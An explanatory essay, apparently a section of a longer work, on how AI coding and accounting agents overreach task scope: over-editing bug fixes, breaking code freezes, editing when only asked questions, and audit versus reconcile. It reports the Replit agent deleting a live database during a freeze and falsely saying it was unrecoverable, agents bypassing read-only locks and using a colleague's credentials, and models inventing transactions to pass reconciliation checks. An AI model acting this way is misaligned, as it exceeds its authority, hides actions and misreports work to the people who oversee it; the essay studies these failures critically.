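Most real bugs have no agreed smallest repair, which makes it hard to say how much of a fix was unnecessary. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by creating the bugs themselves. They took 400 short, working Python functions and changed each in one or two places, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". They kept a function only if its tests then failed.

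Undoing the damage is a known minimal repair. In half of the tasks, it means changing a single token (a basic unit of code such as a name, operator or bracket). No repair changes more than two lines.

The researchers then measured how far each model's repair went beyond the known one. Let d(X, Y) be the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer version. If C is the broken code, R the known repair and M the model's repair, then

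excess distance = d(M, C) − d(R, C).

If a function has 102 tokens, the median length in the set, and one token is wrong, the known repair has a distance of 1/102, or about 0.010. If a model corrects that token and also adds 25 tokens of input checks, which is two or three lines, it has made 26 changes and the function now has 127 tokens. The distance is then 26/127, or about 0.205. The excess over the known repair is 0.195, which happens to equal the average Zhu and colleagues found across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

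Some repairs changed much more code than the task required. In one function a boundary was off by one, and a one-line correction passed all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversions, handling for missing values and code to resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests. Among the models that repaired the function on all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

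The measure is a reasonable guide to what people dislike. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the lower excess distance in 94.8% of cases. But a large excess doesn't always mean a bad repair. In a separate check of 100 working repairs with high excess, an annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

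The extra code can also change what a program does. GPT-5.5 classified 530 of the most heavily edited working repairs, labelling 64.2% as adding broad defensive checks and 34.7% as changing outputs or side effects. One function recorded processor use and wrote each measurement on a separate line. GPT-5.5 repaired the planted faults but also collected the measurements into a single array in JSON, a common data format. Any program that read the old output line by line would fail, and because the tests passed, a team might not find out until then.

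### The effect of one clause

The basic prompt ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The prompts were otherwise identical, so the researchers could attribute any consistent difference in the results to that clause.

| Model | Excess without the clause | Excess with the clause | Solved without | Solved with |
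| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Average of all 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

The named models in this table ran without extended reasoning. The excess fell in all 50 settings, and the share of tasks solved rose in 40 of them, by 2.3 percentage points on average. In the worked example, an excess of 0.131 corresponds to about 16 unnecessary tokens instead of 25, so the clause removed about a third of the excess.

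Zhu and colleagues suggest that the clause makes models treat the existing code as evidence of what the author wanted, which could explain why the models solved more tasks. Another possible explanation is that a model that changes less has fewer chances to break something.

The clause made almost no difference for Opus 4.7, but most of the other models needed it, which suggests that they didn't already take "fix" to imply the smallest edit. However, the basic prompt is a slightly unfair test of the word because it says "fix and complete", and a model could reasonably read "complete" as an invitation to add missing checks. Both prompts include "complete", so this doesn't undermine the measured effect of the clause, but the figure of 0.195 may overstate how far models stray when someone simply asks them to fix a bug.

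More exact wording reduced the excess further. With one smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the clause reduced it from 0.123 to 0.074, asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and a budget of three lines reduced it to 0.024. The model solved between 79% and 81% of the tasks under all of these instructions. A line budget suits bugs known to be tiny, but a user with a real bug seldom knows how many lines the repair needs.

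Letting a model reason at length before answering had no consistent effect. It barely changed the size of GPT-5.5's edits. For GPT-5.4, it raised the excess from 0.327 to 0.395 under the basic prompt but lowered it from 0.285 to 0.226 when the prompt included the clause. Perhaps a model that reasons longer thinks of more improvements, but is more likely to reject them when the clause gives it a reason to.

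Larger models weren't reliably better at leaving the rest of the code alone either. The researchers tested a family of Qwen coding models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Bigger models generally solved more tasks, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

### Training a model to change less

Users could avoid writing the clause every time if models learned the habit in training. Zhu and colleagues tried four ways of teaching it to a small model, Qwen3-4B, using 4,141 damaged programs:

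- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the known minimal repairs.
- Filtered fine-tuning used the model's own working repairs, choosing the three with the smallest edits for each program.
- Preference training showed the model pairs of its working repairs and favoured the smaller edit.
- Reinforcement learning had the model attempt each repair 16 times and scored every attempt.

They tested the trained model on 20 kinds of fault not in the training data, and on a general coding benchmark to see whether it had lost other skills.

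| Training method | Unfamiliar faults repaired | Excess distance | Change on the general coding test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

A model trained with supervised fine-tuning repaired 93.2% of familiar faults but fewer than half of unfamiliar ones, apparently because it had learned to reverse particular kinds of damage. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of small edits and retained skill.

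In reinforcement learning, a working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess distance and a failed one scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. That ranking is strange for a hotfix, since a shop that can't take orders would rather have a bloated repair than none. It did no obvious harm here, perhaps because a small repair was always available.

The habit carried over to real Java bugs that each affected a single method. Training reduced the model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060, and the share of bugs it repaired went from 7.4% to 7.0%. Those success rates are so low that the result is weak evidence about the hard bugs people give to larger models.

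Keeping repairs small is harder still in whole projects. *Refine After Generation* (2026) tested two existing methods that train models to make small repairs to single functions. Both made patches for whole projects less correct in all four agent systems. Goel and colleagues also cite this work for the finding that prompts asking for minimal changes barely help at that scale. Trimming the patch in a separate step after the agent had written it worked better, making patches much smaller and increasing the number of tasks solved by up to 42. The large benefit of a single clause may therefore be limited to short functions, where the model is given all the code it is supposed to preserve.

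### What fills the larger patches

Agents' patches for whole projects are usually longer than the ones developers wrote for the same problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that this length makes the patches hard for people to check. Most of the extra length is not overreach.

Goel and colleagues examined 6,728 successful patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in Python projects. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, or 1.09 times as many excluding test files. The researchers then undid each block of changed code in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this measure, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's.

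That comparison depends on how needed blocks are counted. A block can matter even if no test covers it, so the researchers added a second check, which also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Developers then came out ahead by 4.5 percentage points. The second check favours developers because it uses their patch as the standard, so the safest conclusion is that the two groups are close.

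The researchers found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they could probe changed the program's behaviour, typically by making it raise or suppress an error on inputs near those in the bug report. These may be changes outside B in the earlier condition, although some could be improvements that a maintainer would want.

Very little of this code was left over from debugging. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, and 83% were added with the fix itself. *Adversarial Review* (2026) gives an example of how that can happen. The task was to add an option to a tool that writes tables, and a single agent did this correctly in 24 lines. In the version that added a reviewer to question the main agent's plan and a critic to check those questions, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately.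 The critic didn't reject the question as out of scope, and the main agent made an unrequested change to reading and removed an existing setting. The patch grew to 32 lines and failed the tests.

Models can recognise some of the unneeded code in their own patches when asked. Goel and colleagues had models justify every change in a finished patch and drop whatever they couldn't justify. About two thirds of the dropped code was unneeded, but the models found only 35.5% of all the unneeded code. This suggests that it's worth asking an agent to check its patch for unneeded changes, but that it will miss most of them.

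### Why people tidy up more than agents do

Developers often restructure nearby code while they fix something else. *Refactoring Runaway* compared how often people and agents do this on 128 issues from Java projects. The issues included bugs and new features, but none was mainly a request for refactoring. A detection tool found at least one refactoring in 36.72% of the human patches and 21.43% of the 3,691 agent patches. Human patches averaged 1.75 refactorings, compared with 0.66 for agent patches.

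The 12 models in this study are old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the agent figure may not describe current systems. The human figure comes from 47 of 128 patches, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way. Even with that margin, it is higher than the agent figure.

Some of the refactorings were part of the task. For example, the tool counts adding a parameter to a method as a refactoring, and a fix may need that. One language model classified 54% of the refactorings in the agents' patches as necessary for the task, and another classified 42% as necessary. The study did not classify the human patches this way, so the share of people who went beyond the task is unknown.

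Even so, people mix tidying with repairs. Researchers call this "floss refactoring", after the small daily habit, and call refactoring done as a separate job "root-canal refactoring". *Refactoring Runaway* cites an earlier study in which only about half of the code in bug-fixing changes contributed to the fix. If a convention requires nearly everyone to conform, as Lewis thought, then "bug fix" doesn't carry a convention against tidying up.

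This doesn't mean that agents may do the same. Developers who fix bugs in their own projects often decide the scope. They know which parts of the code are due for replacement, and they will have to maintain the result. An implied constraint limits someone acting on another person's instructions, as an agent nearly always is. A fairer human comparison would be a contractor who gets a bug report for an unfamiliar project, but the study doesn't separate out such contractors.

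Reviewers do object when agents overstep. In one case, an agent asked to increase a time limit in an unreliable test added a large amount of defensive code. The developers told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum" and had it remove the extra code before they would go on. They evidently assumed a limit on the changes that the original request hadn't stated, which fits Gilbert's view that a convention can survive many breaches.

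Counting how often people and agents tidy up also doesn't show how much they change each time. In another project, an issue asked for the removal of three lines of dead code (code that nothing uses any more). The agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files, too many to review properly as part of a three-line clean-up. The main comparison also leaves out two agent patches that rolled an entire project back to an older version, one of them changing 476 files. The researchers had good reason to exclude them, because the tool had miscounted the rollbacks as more than a thousand refactorings, but the patches were still serious overreach. An agent that tidies up less often than a developer could therefore do more damage overall if it occasionally makes changes this large.

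Unrequested refactoring was also associated with broken builds. After controlling for factors such as task difficulty and patch size, agent patches that contained refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling. They were no more likely to solve the issue. This is only a correlation, and agents that misunderstood the code may have been more likely to refactor it.

Many teams would probably accept an ordinary bug fix that also gives a variable in the repaired function a clearer name. A hotfix leaves less room for such changes because every extra line takes time to check while customers wait. None of these studies gave agents the same fault under both names, so it isn't known whether agents distinguish between the two.

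## Code freeze, read-only and questions: when nothing should be changed

A hotfix allows one small change to live software, but a code freeze rules out even finished, tested improvements because the timing is wrong.

Teams often freeze code before a release so that customers get the version the team tested. Companies also freeze live systems over holidays, when a mistake would hurt customers immediately and few engineers would be around to fix it. This is the main purpose of the "production change locks" in *Change Management*, part of the staff handbook at GitLab, which hosts other organisations' code. The hard locks cover the days around US Thanksgiving and the time from 20 December to 5 January. Soft locks, which block less, cover most of every weekend.

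Few freezes are so strict that the permitted set P contains only the starting state s:

- A hard lock at GitLab still admits repairs during a serious incident, if the on-call engineer and the incident manager approve. Anything else needs an exception from a vice president or a delegate.
- A soft lock also admits low-risk infrastructure changes and code releases that need no database changes afterwards.
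- Kubernetes, an open-source project for running software across many machines, merges only critical bug fixes during the four weeks or so before a release.
- Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, tightens its rules in stages. Under Debian's *Updates to the trixie freeze policy* (2024), even the last stage admits targeted bug fixes and updates to translations and documentation.

An agent can't tell from the word "freeze" which of these rules applies. It can safely assume that P contains s, plus whatever someone authorized to make exceptions has approved.

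### What a freeze leaves unclear

A "code freeze" presumably also forbids engineers and agents from altering database records directly, although the term mentions only code. It can't require every record to stay still, because a live database changes whenever a customer places an order. GitLab's rules support this reading. They treat running a database script on a live server as a risky change, which even a soft lock blocks. They treat investigating a problem differently, but the handbook says this should typically involve only read-only operations, which look at data without altering it.

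Configuration causes more trouble. Many companies use feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off without new code. GitLab counts switching a flag as a change to the live system. GitLab's *Add PCL notice and links to Feature Flags enablement process* added a warning to the instructions for using flags after people had unintentionally changed the live system during a soft lock.

Engineers have also disagreed about whether a freeze covers routine releases. In GitLab's *PCL Language regarding deploys is not clear*, a member of the release team reported that new code was still going out during a lock to "canary" servers, a small part of the live system that gets each version first. The team had been "violating the intent" of the lock without knowing it. The current rules allow these releases during a soft lock and forbid them during a hard one. If trained staff can accidentally break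 their own company's freeze, an agent new to the project probably will too. But these were borderline cases, and they give no reason to doubt that a freeze forbids deleting customers' records.

A code freeze can conflict with the need for a hotfix in an emergency. If the checkout page fails on Christmas Eve, leaving it alone could do more harm than repairing it. GitLab leaves that decision to the people on call. An agent could investigate, prepare a repair and explain the risk, then wait for approval before deploying anything.

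Being able to make a change doesn't mean it is allowed. During a feature freeze of the Ubuntu operating system, the upload queue "is not actually frozen", so developers have to hold back new features themselves. A GitLab release tool has a setting that overrides an active lock, but GitLab's *Production Change Lock* warns that using the setting does not count as an exemption. An agent's harness may likewise give it tools that can break a freeze without any warning.

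### The Replit incident of July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days building an app with it. On 18 July, he reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

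Lemkin had given the agent clear instructions. Fortune reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which would rule out changes to data as well as code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes another instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent was also supposed to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

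Lemkin later said he had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters, but reports differ about what it was. According to SaaStr, he was warning it about changes during freezes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes the remark right after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, so he may have been talking about fake data.

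When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent confirmed it and wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. It rated the severity of the damage at 95 out of 100. SaaStr's account repeats the explanation about empty queries. Such explanations are weak evidence of what led to the command, because the model writes them after the event, in reply to an angry user. The agent may still have mistaken an empty result for a broken database and tried to repair it.

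The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. Lemkin reported on 19 July that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, had worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start guide already said that rollbacks include database changes. SaaStr calls the false claim deception, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so ignorance seems at least as likely an explanation.

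On 20 July, Lemkin tried to freeze the code again. He posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze and that the agent broke the new one seconds later.

Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, writing that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". Development and production shared a database, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent that thought it was working on test data could have made the same mistake, although the freeze covered that work too.

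People often cite the incident as an example of an agent ignoring a code freeze, but it can't show how much the term itself conveys, because the agent also broke explicit limits that Lemkin had stated repeatedly. Isolating the term's effect would require similar sessions in which the user mentioned a freeze but never explained it.

Damage on this scale is rare in public records of agents' work. Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse system damage in only 11 of their 16,118 episodes, most of which involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority. Their data come from developers who chose to publish their sessions, so the worst failures in private company systems may be missing.

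### What Replit changed

Within days, Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases and limiting the agent to the development one by default. It also improved rollbacks and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation. The separate databases are probably the most important change because they protect live data even if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction.

Masad responded to the "code freeze" complaint with a mode for planning and conversation only, which Replit (2025) introduced that September as Plan mode. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, users could ask questions and discuss ideas without the agent changing their code or data. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

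The switch was also faulty. Replit's *April 3, 2026* (2026) announced a fix and said that turning on Plan mode mid-conversation had previously been "silently ignored". People often want to stop changes after they have seen something go wrong, so this was a bad time for the control to fail. A user who had switched it on would reasonably have believed that the code was safe.

Replit's current guidance, *Plan vs build mode*, no longer requires a separate mode for planning. Users can ask for a plan, but should say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. Whether the code stays unchanged therefore depends at least partly on how the agent interprets the user's wording.

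### Questions that agents treat as instructions

Plan mode met a need, because agents sometimes start editing when a user only wants an answer. Tang and colleagues identify two recurring patterns of overreach in their sessions. In one, the agent treats a discussion question or a request for an explanation as permission to change code.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured how often this happens. Capable models may recognise an invented scenario as a test and behave differently, so Lim and Neo started from real coding sessions that developers had made public. They cut each session partway through and had the model under test continue as the agent for up to three more exchanges, while DeepSeek V4 Flash played the user and produced the results of the agent's commands. A judge, also DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored only the new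 part.

The study used 100 sessions, three scenarios and three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro), for a total of 900 audits. In one scenario, the user only asks questions. In another, the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked. In the third, the system rejects the agent's login details while a colleague's are within reach. The agents used the colleague's details in 1 to 6 of every 100 cases, depending on the model. In some runs the agent never came across those details, so the rate might be higher if agents found them more often.

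The continuations were fairly convincing. A judge compared transcripts with a separate set of real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios built from scratch. In five of the 900 audits, the model voiced some suspicion that it might be in a test, but no model said outright that it was.

In the question scenario, the simulated user asked things like how to deploy the program or why part of it was slow, and never asked for a change. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one run, the user asked how feasible something would be, and DeepSeek built it and replied, "I've implemented it locally". In another, the user asked Kimi why it had chosen a particular way of handling errors. Kimi agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files, also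 making a change the user hadn't mentioned.

A human annotator checked ten of the question cases without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only documents or code comments, which don't affect how a program runs. The annotator didn't count these edits, but the judge's written rule covered any change to a file, and Lim and Neo kept that rule. After weighting the sample to match the full set, they estimated that the annotator would accept 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, or about 29 of the 52 flagged cases, though a sample of ten is too small to give a precise figure.

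Debian accepts documentation updates during a full freeze, but its freeze protects a release from new faults, which a corrected manual is unlikely to introduce. This gives the annotator little support, because someone who has only asked a question still has to notice an unrequested edit and decide whether to keep it. Some documents also contain instructions that coding agents read at the start of a session, so an edit can change what an agent does in later sessions. The strict rule therefore seems right for measuring whether agents leave files alone, but its totals are not a count of harmful changes.

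It is also debatable how many of the remaining edits were mistakes. An agent had written every line of code in all the original sessions, so these users were accustomed to delegating. When such a user asks "is there a better way to do this?", they may well want the agent to implement it. In one run, Kimi's reasoning included the remark that the message was a question "but it might be inviting a solution". That guess can't be checked, because the user was simulated and had no real wishes, only instructions never to ask for changes.

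The differences between models are easier to interpret because all three continued the same sessions. Kimi edited files about twice as often as DeepSeek and five times as often as Terra, though the simulated user's wording could vary between runs. DeepSeek's results need some extra caution because the judge came from the same model family.

### A lock that may be a mistake

In the locked-file scenario, the user discusses a new feature with the agent, and the discussion makes clear which file has to change. The user then asks the agent to go ahead. When the agent tries to edit the file, it gets a read-only error.

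The models got around the protection, or tried to, in 87% to 94% of cases, Terra most often. They generally treated the error as an obstacle to clear. In one run, Terra found signs that someone had protected the file deliberately, but removed the protection anyway and described this as routine maintenance. It never told the user that it had unlocked the file.

Still, a read-only file is ambiguous. Someone may have locked it because another program generates its contents or because a colleague is reworking it. It may also be read-only by accident, perhaps after someone copied it from a backup. An accident is more plausible here because the user had just asked for a change that required editing the file.

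Lim and Neo therefore ran the same 100 cases again with a written rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek went from doing so in around 90 cases each to none, but Kimi still broke the rule in 13 cases. Stating a limit also changed what models did in the bug-fixing tests by Zhu and colleagues, though the effect was smaller.

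The two models that stopped were clearly able to respect the lock. Without the rule, they either didn't interpret the lock as a prohibition or gave more weight to the user's request. Kimi's remaining cases are harder to explain as misunderstandings. In one, it called the rule a "hard constraint" in its reasoning and then concluded that it needed to "work around it".

In another case, Kimi first tried to make the file editable, then reread the rule, left the file alone and put the change in a different one. Whether this respects the lock depends on why the file is locked, so the agent needs to find that out before choosing what to do. Putting new code elsewhere may be right if a program regenerates the locked file every night. But if a colleague locked the file to keep a feature stable, changing that feature from another file defeats the purpose.

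### How a competent colleague would decide

An experienced engineer who found the file locked would first look for the reason. Without changing anything, they could check whether other files in the same folder are locked too, whether a note at the top of the file says that a program generates it, and whether the project's history shows who locked it and when.

If the reason remained unclear, the engineer would tell the user that the file is read-only and ask whether to unlock it. Even a user who had just asked for the edit would want to know, because they may have forgotten the lock or never known about it. Meanwhile, the engineer could work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

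Questions need a different kind of judgement because people often phrase requests as questions. "Can you fix the login page?" is plainly a request. "Why is the login page slow?" usually asks for a cause, and an explanation answers it fully. A user could add "Don't change anything yet" without contradiction, so by Grice's test for inferences, any request for a repair is only inferred from the question.

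A good reply to the question about slowness would therefore give the cause, describe a possible fix and offer to make it. The investigation should be read-only, as GitLab's handbook recommends for live systems. The word "audit" also implies examining things without altering them.

Whether to act or ask first also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the user wants the change now, a the cost of making it if they don't, and w the cost of waiting for a reply if they do. Acting at once has the lower expected cost only if

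(1 − p) × a < p × w, which means p > a / (a + w).

Suppose an unwanted edit takes ten minutes to review and undo, and a reply takes one minute. The agent should act only if it is more than about 91% sure that the user wants the change. For a deletion that would take a week of work to repair, say 2,400 minutes, the threshold rises to 99.96%. These figures are illustrative, but when the user is present, an unwanted edit usually does more harm than a short wait.

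If the user has gone home for the night, waiting for an answer might delay the work by eight hours, and the threshold for the ten-minute edit falls to about 2%. An agent could reasonably try the change on a separate copy of the code, which the user can discard in the morning. Asking too often is also a problem. In some of the constraint violations that Tang and colleagues found, agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to.

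This calculation applies only when the agent doesn't know what the user wants and the user has the right to decide. During a freeze, an agent must not make a change even if it is 99% sure that the change would help, because the decision belongs to whoever can grant exceptions. If nobody with that authority is available overnight, the change has to wait.

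## Audit, review and reconcile: examining accounts without making them agree

Agents often miss the informal expectation that they shouldn't edit anything when asked only a question. Accountants have put similar expectations in writing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries use, distinguishes four kinds of work on a company's accounts. They differ mainly in assurance, which is how much confidence a reader can take from the accountant's report.

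| Term | What the accountant does | What the report offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | Tests the accounts against evidence such as contracts, bank confirmations and stock counts | Reasonable assurance: an opinion on whether the accounts are fair |
| Review | Mostly questions management and looks for figures that don't make sense together | Limited assurance: a statement that nothing suggested a serious error |
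| Compilation | Helps management put its own figures into the form of accounts | No assurance |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out particular checks agreed with the client | Findings only, with no opinion |

An audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor looks for material errors, meaning errors large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts, and might trace a sample of invoices back to contracts and payments. In a review, the accountant might ask why revenue rose while deliveries fell, and would investigate further only if the answer was unconvincing. Someone compiling accounts doesn't have to check the invoices, but can't knowingly put their name to misleading figures.

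Each term also limits what the accountant may claim afterwards. Suppose a client asks for agreed-upon procedures that compare 25 invoices with delivery notes, and 23 match. The report should give only that result. Adding that the invoicing system is reliable would turn a finding into an opinion. An agent that skims a ledger and says it has "audited" the accounts makes a similar mistake, even if it hasn't changed any entries.

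Most people who ask an agent to "review my accounts" probably don't have limited assurance in mind. They may just want someone else to check the figures. But in both the everyday and professional senses, a review should leave the figures unchanged. In a compilation, by contrast, the accountant helps produce the accounts.

### Why an auditor may not correct the books

OpenStax's *Describe Fraud in Financial Statements and Sarbanes-Oxley Act Requirements* explains that a company's management is responsible for its financial statements, and that investors and lenders rely on them. An auditor gives those outsiders an independent opinion on the statements. If the auditor had also written some of the entries, the opinion would partly cover the auditor's own work, which the profession's ethics code calls a self-review threat.

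Suppose an auditor finds a $40,000 sale in December's accounts that belongs in January. Under the international standards, the auditor tells management and asks them to correct it. If management refuses and the error is material, the auditor has to say so in the opinion. For a private company, the auditor can often draft the correcting entry if management understands and approves it. The rules for listed companies are stricter. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from keeping the books of the listed companies they audit.

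The corrected accounts would look the same whoever moved the sale, so only the log can show whether the auditor kept to the rule.

Clients can lift most implied constraints, but they can't always lift this rule. A developer who wants a wider refactoring can tell the agent to change the tax-related code too. A listed company can't tell its auditor to "fix whatever you find" and still get an independent opinion, because the rule protects investors who took no part in the conversation. A small shop owner who only wants tidy books can ask an agent to both check and correct them, but shouldn't present the result to a bank as an independent audit.

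### Audit in software security

Programmers use "audit" to mean a search for security flaws, but adding one word to an audit command can make it repair the flaws too. The command `npm audit` checks a JavaScript project's outside packages against a list of known flaws and prints a report. `npm audit fix` also installs newer versions of the affected packages, within the version ranges the project allows. With the `--force` option, it can install versions outside those ranges, which may break the program. `pip-audit`, a similar tool for Python, has a `--fix` option.

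An agent told to "audit our dependencies" should therefore run the plain command and report what it finds. The owner may have good reasons not to update yet. A flaw might be in a testing tool that never runs on the live system, or the team might be in a code freeze.

The plain command returns an error code when it finds flaws, which can look much like a failed test to an agent. In Lim and Neo's experiment, agents usually treated a read-only error as an obstacle to clear. An agent might do the same here and run the fix until the error goes away.

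Security audits have no general independence rule. A consultant who finds a flaw can usually repair it if the client agrees. One exception is the SOC 2 report on a company's security controls, which American software firms often show to customers. Licensed accountants issue these reports, so their profession's independence rules apply.

### Reconcile: explaining the difference

Reconciling two records means finding and explaining every difference between them. Accountants commonly reconcile a company's bank statement with its ledger, the company's own record of its transactions. The two often differ for innocent reasons, such as a cheque that nobody has cashed yet.

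In an example from Panaversity, which publishes courses on AI agents, the bank shows $45,230 and the ledger shows $44,890, a difference of $340. Suppose an accountant traces the difference to four causes.

| | Bank statement | Ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance on 31 March | $45,230 | $44,890 |
| Cheque that a supplier hasn't cashed | −$1,200 | |
| Deposit that the bank credited on 1 April | +$750 | |
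| Bank fee missing from the ledger | | −$20 |
| Payment of $540 entered as $450 | | −$90 |
| Corrected balance | $44,780 | $44,780 |

Neither starting figure was right. The company really had $44,780 once everything in progress went through.

An agent could make the records match much faster by adding $340 of "other income" to the ledger, which bookkeepers call a plug entry. The ledger would then show $45,230, the same as the bank, but the company would believe it had $450 more than it did. When the supplier cashed the cheque and the deposit arrived, the bank balance would fall to $44,780 and the records would differ again, now by $450.

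A smaller plug can be harder to spot. Suppose the agent explains everything except the last $90 and records that amount as "miscellaneous expense". The ledger now has the correct balance of $44,780, but the $540 payment is still in the books as $450, and nobody knows why the $90 was missing. If an employee had altered the cheque, the plug would have hidden the theft.

The general form makes the problem clear. Let b be the bank's balance and l the ledger's, with corrections x₁ to xₘ on the bank's side and y₁ to yₙ on the ledger's. The totals agree if

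b + x₁ + … + xₘ = l + y₁ + … + yₙ.

Anyone can satisfy this equation without checking any transactions, by entering a single ledger correction of b − l. Agreement therefore means little unless each correction reflects a real event and has evidence to support it. In the terms used earlier, the equation describes the goal set G, and the requirement that corrections reflect real events belongs to P.

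The bank fee and the mistyped payment need new entries in the ledger, while the cheque and the deposit only need time to clear. The word "reconcile" doesn't specify whether the agent should post the new entries or just list them. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding differences and then explaining or correcting them, which allows either. Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* advises users to state whether they want a report, correcting entries or both. If the user hasn't said, the agent can draft the entries and leave them for someone to approve.

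### Entries invented to pass a check

In July 2025, Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test in which models closed a real software company's books month by month for a year. Closing the books means recording and checking a month's financial activity so that its figures are final. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the company had millions of dollars in revenue and that a human accountant's figures served as the standard. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

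Some of this was ordinary error. Models put transactions in the wrong category, or recorded them before understanding the source data and then struggled to undo the mistake. The errors built up from month to month, and the models eventually stopped trying to correct them.

But the models had also been passing reconciliation checks. Readers in a discussion on frontpage, a site that carries Hacker News threads, quoted Penrose's explanation that the models could get past a check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". Penrose had explicitly told them not to, so they broke a written rule as well as violating the meaning of "reconcile". Better arithmetic wouldn't have prevented this. The quoted passages don't include a count, so it isn't clear how much of the half million dollars came from invented entries.

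People do this too. An anonymous commenter in the same discussion wrote that bookkeepers very commonly create transactions to make the books reconcile and that this was "not okay", though such a comment is poor evidence of how common the habit is.

The models tested in AccountingBench are now several generations old, but *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of the same problem under more controlled conditions. The researchers gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from invented companies. For each bundle, a model had to write the accounting entries, cite the supporting documents and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. In 230 of the 710 cases, the researchers had planted a contradiction that made the documents impossible to reconcile, and the right response was to name the contradiction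 and leave the balance sheet blank.

The models detected a contradiction in 80% of their attempts at these cases and identified the correct type in 72%. They did worse on the 480 ordinary cases, where the best model, GPT-5, produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46.5% of the time.

Many of the wrong balance sheets came from errors in addition. DeepSeek Chat's entries implied the correct balance sheet in 47% of the ordinary cases, but the one it wrote was correct in only 7%. To see whether models could fix these errors, the researchers used a program that totalled a model's entries and reported any disagreement with its balance sheet. For example, it might report that the model had put current assets at $48,500 while its entries gave $51,300. One round of this feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models whose results the researchers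 plot.

The same feedback made models worse at reporting contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on those cases fell by 52 points, Qwen 3's by 17 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 13. This experiment used a smaller set of records with only 23 contradictory cases, so the drops amount to about twelve, four and three cases. Gemini's drop could easily be chance, but Haiku's is too large to dismiss.

Tumpati and colleagues think that the reported differences push a model to make the figures agree when it should be questioning the documents. They describe this happening when the model's first answer has missed the contradiction. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that missed the contradiction at first would have failed without the feedback too. Perhaps the feedback also led some models to withdraw a correct warning, or the instructions for this version of the test made them less likely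 to give one. Giving an agent a check on totals seems risky unless the agent can also report that the records don't reconcile.

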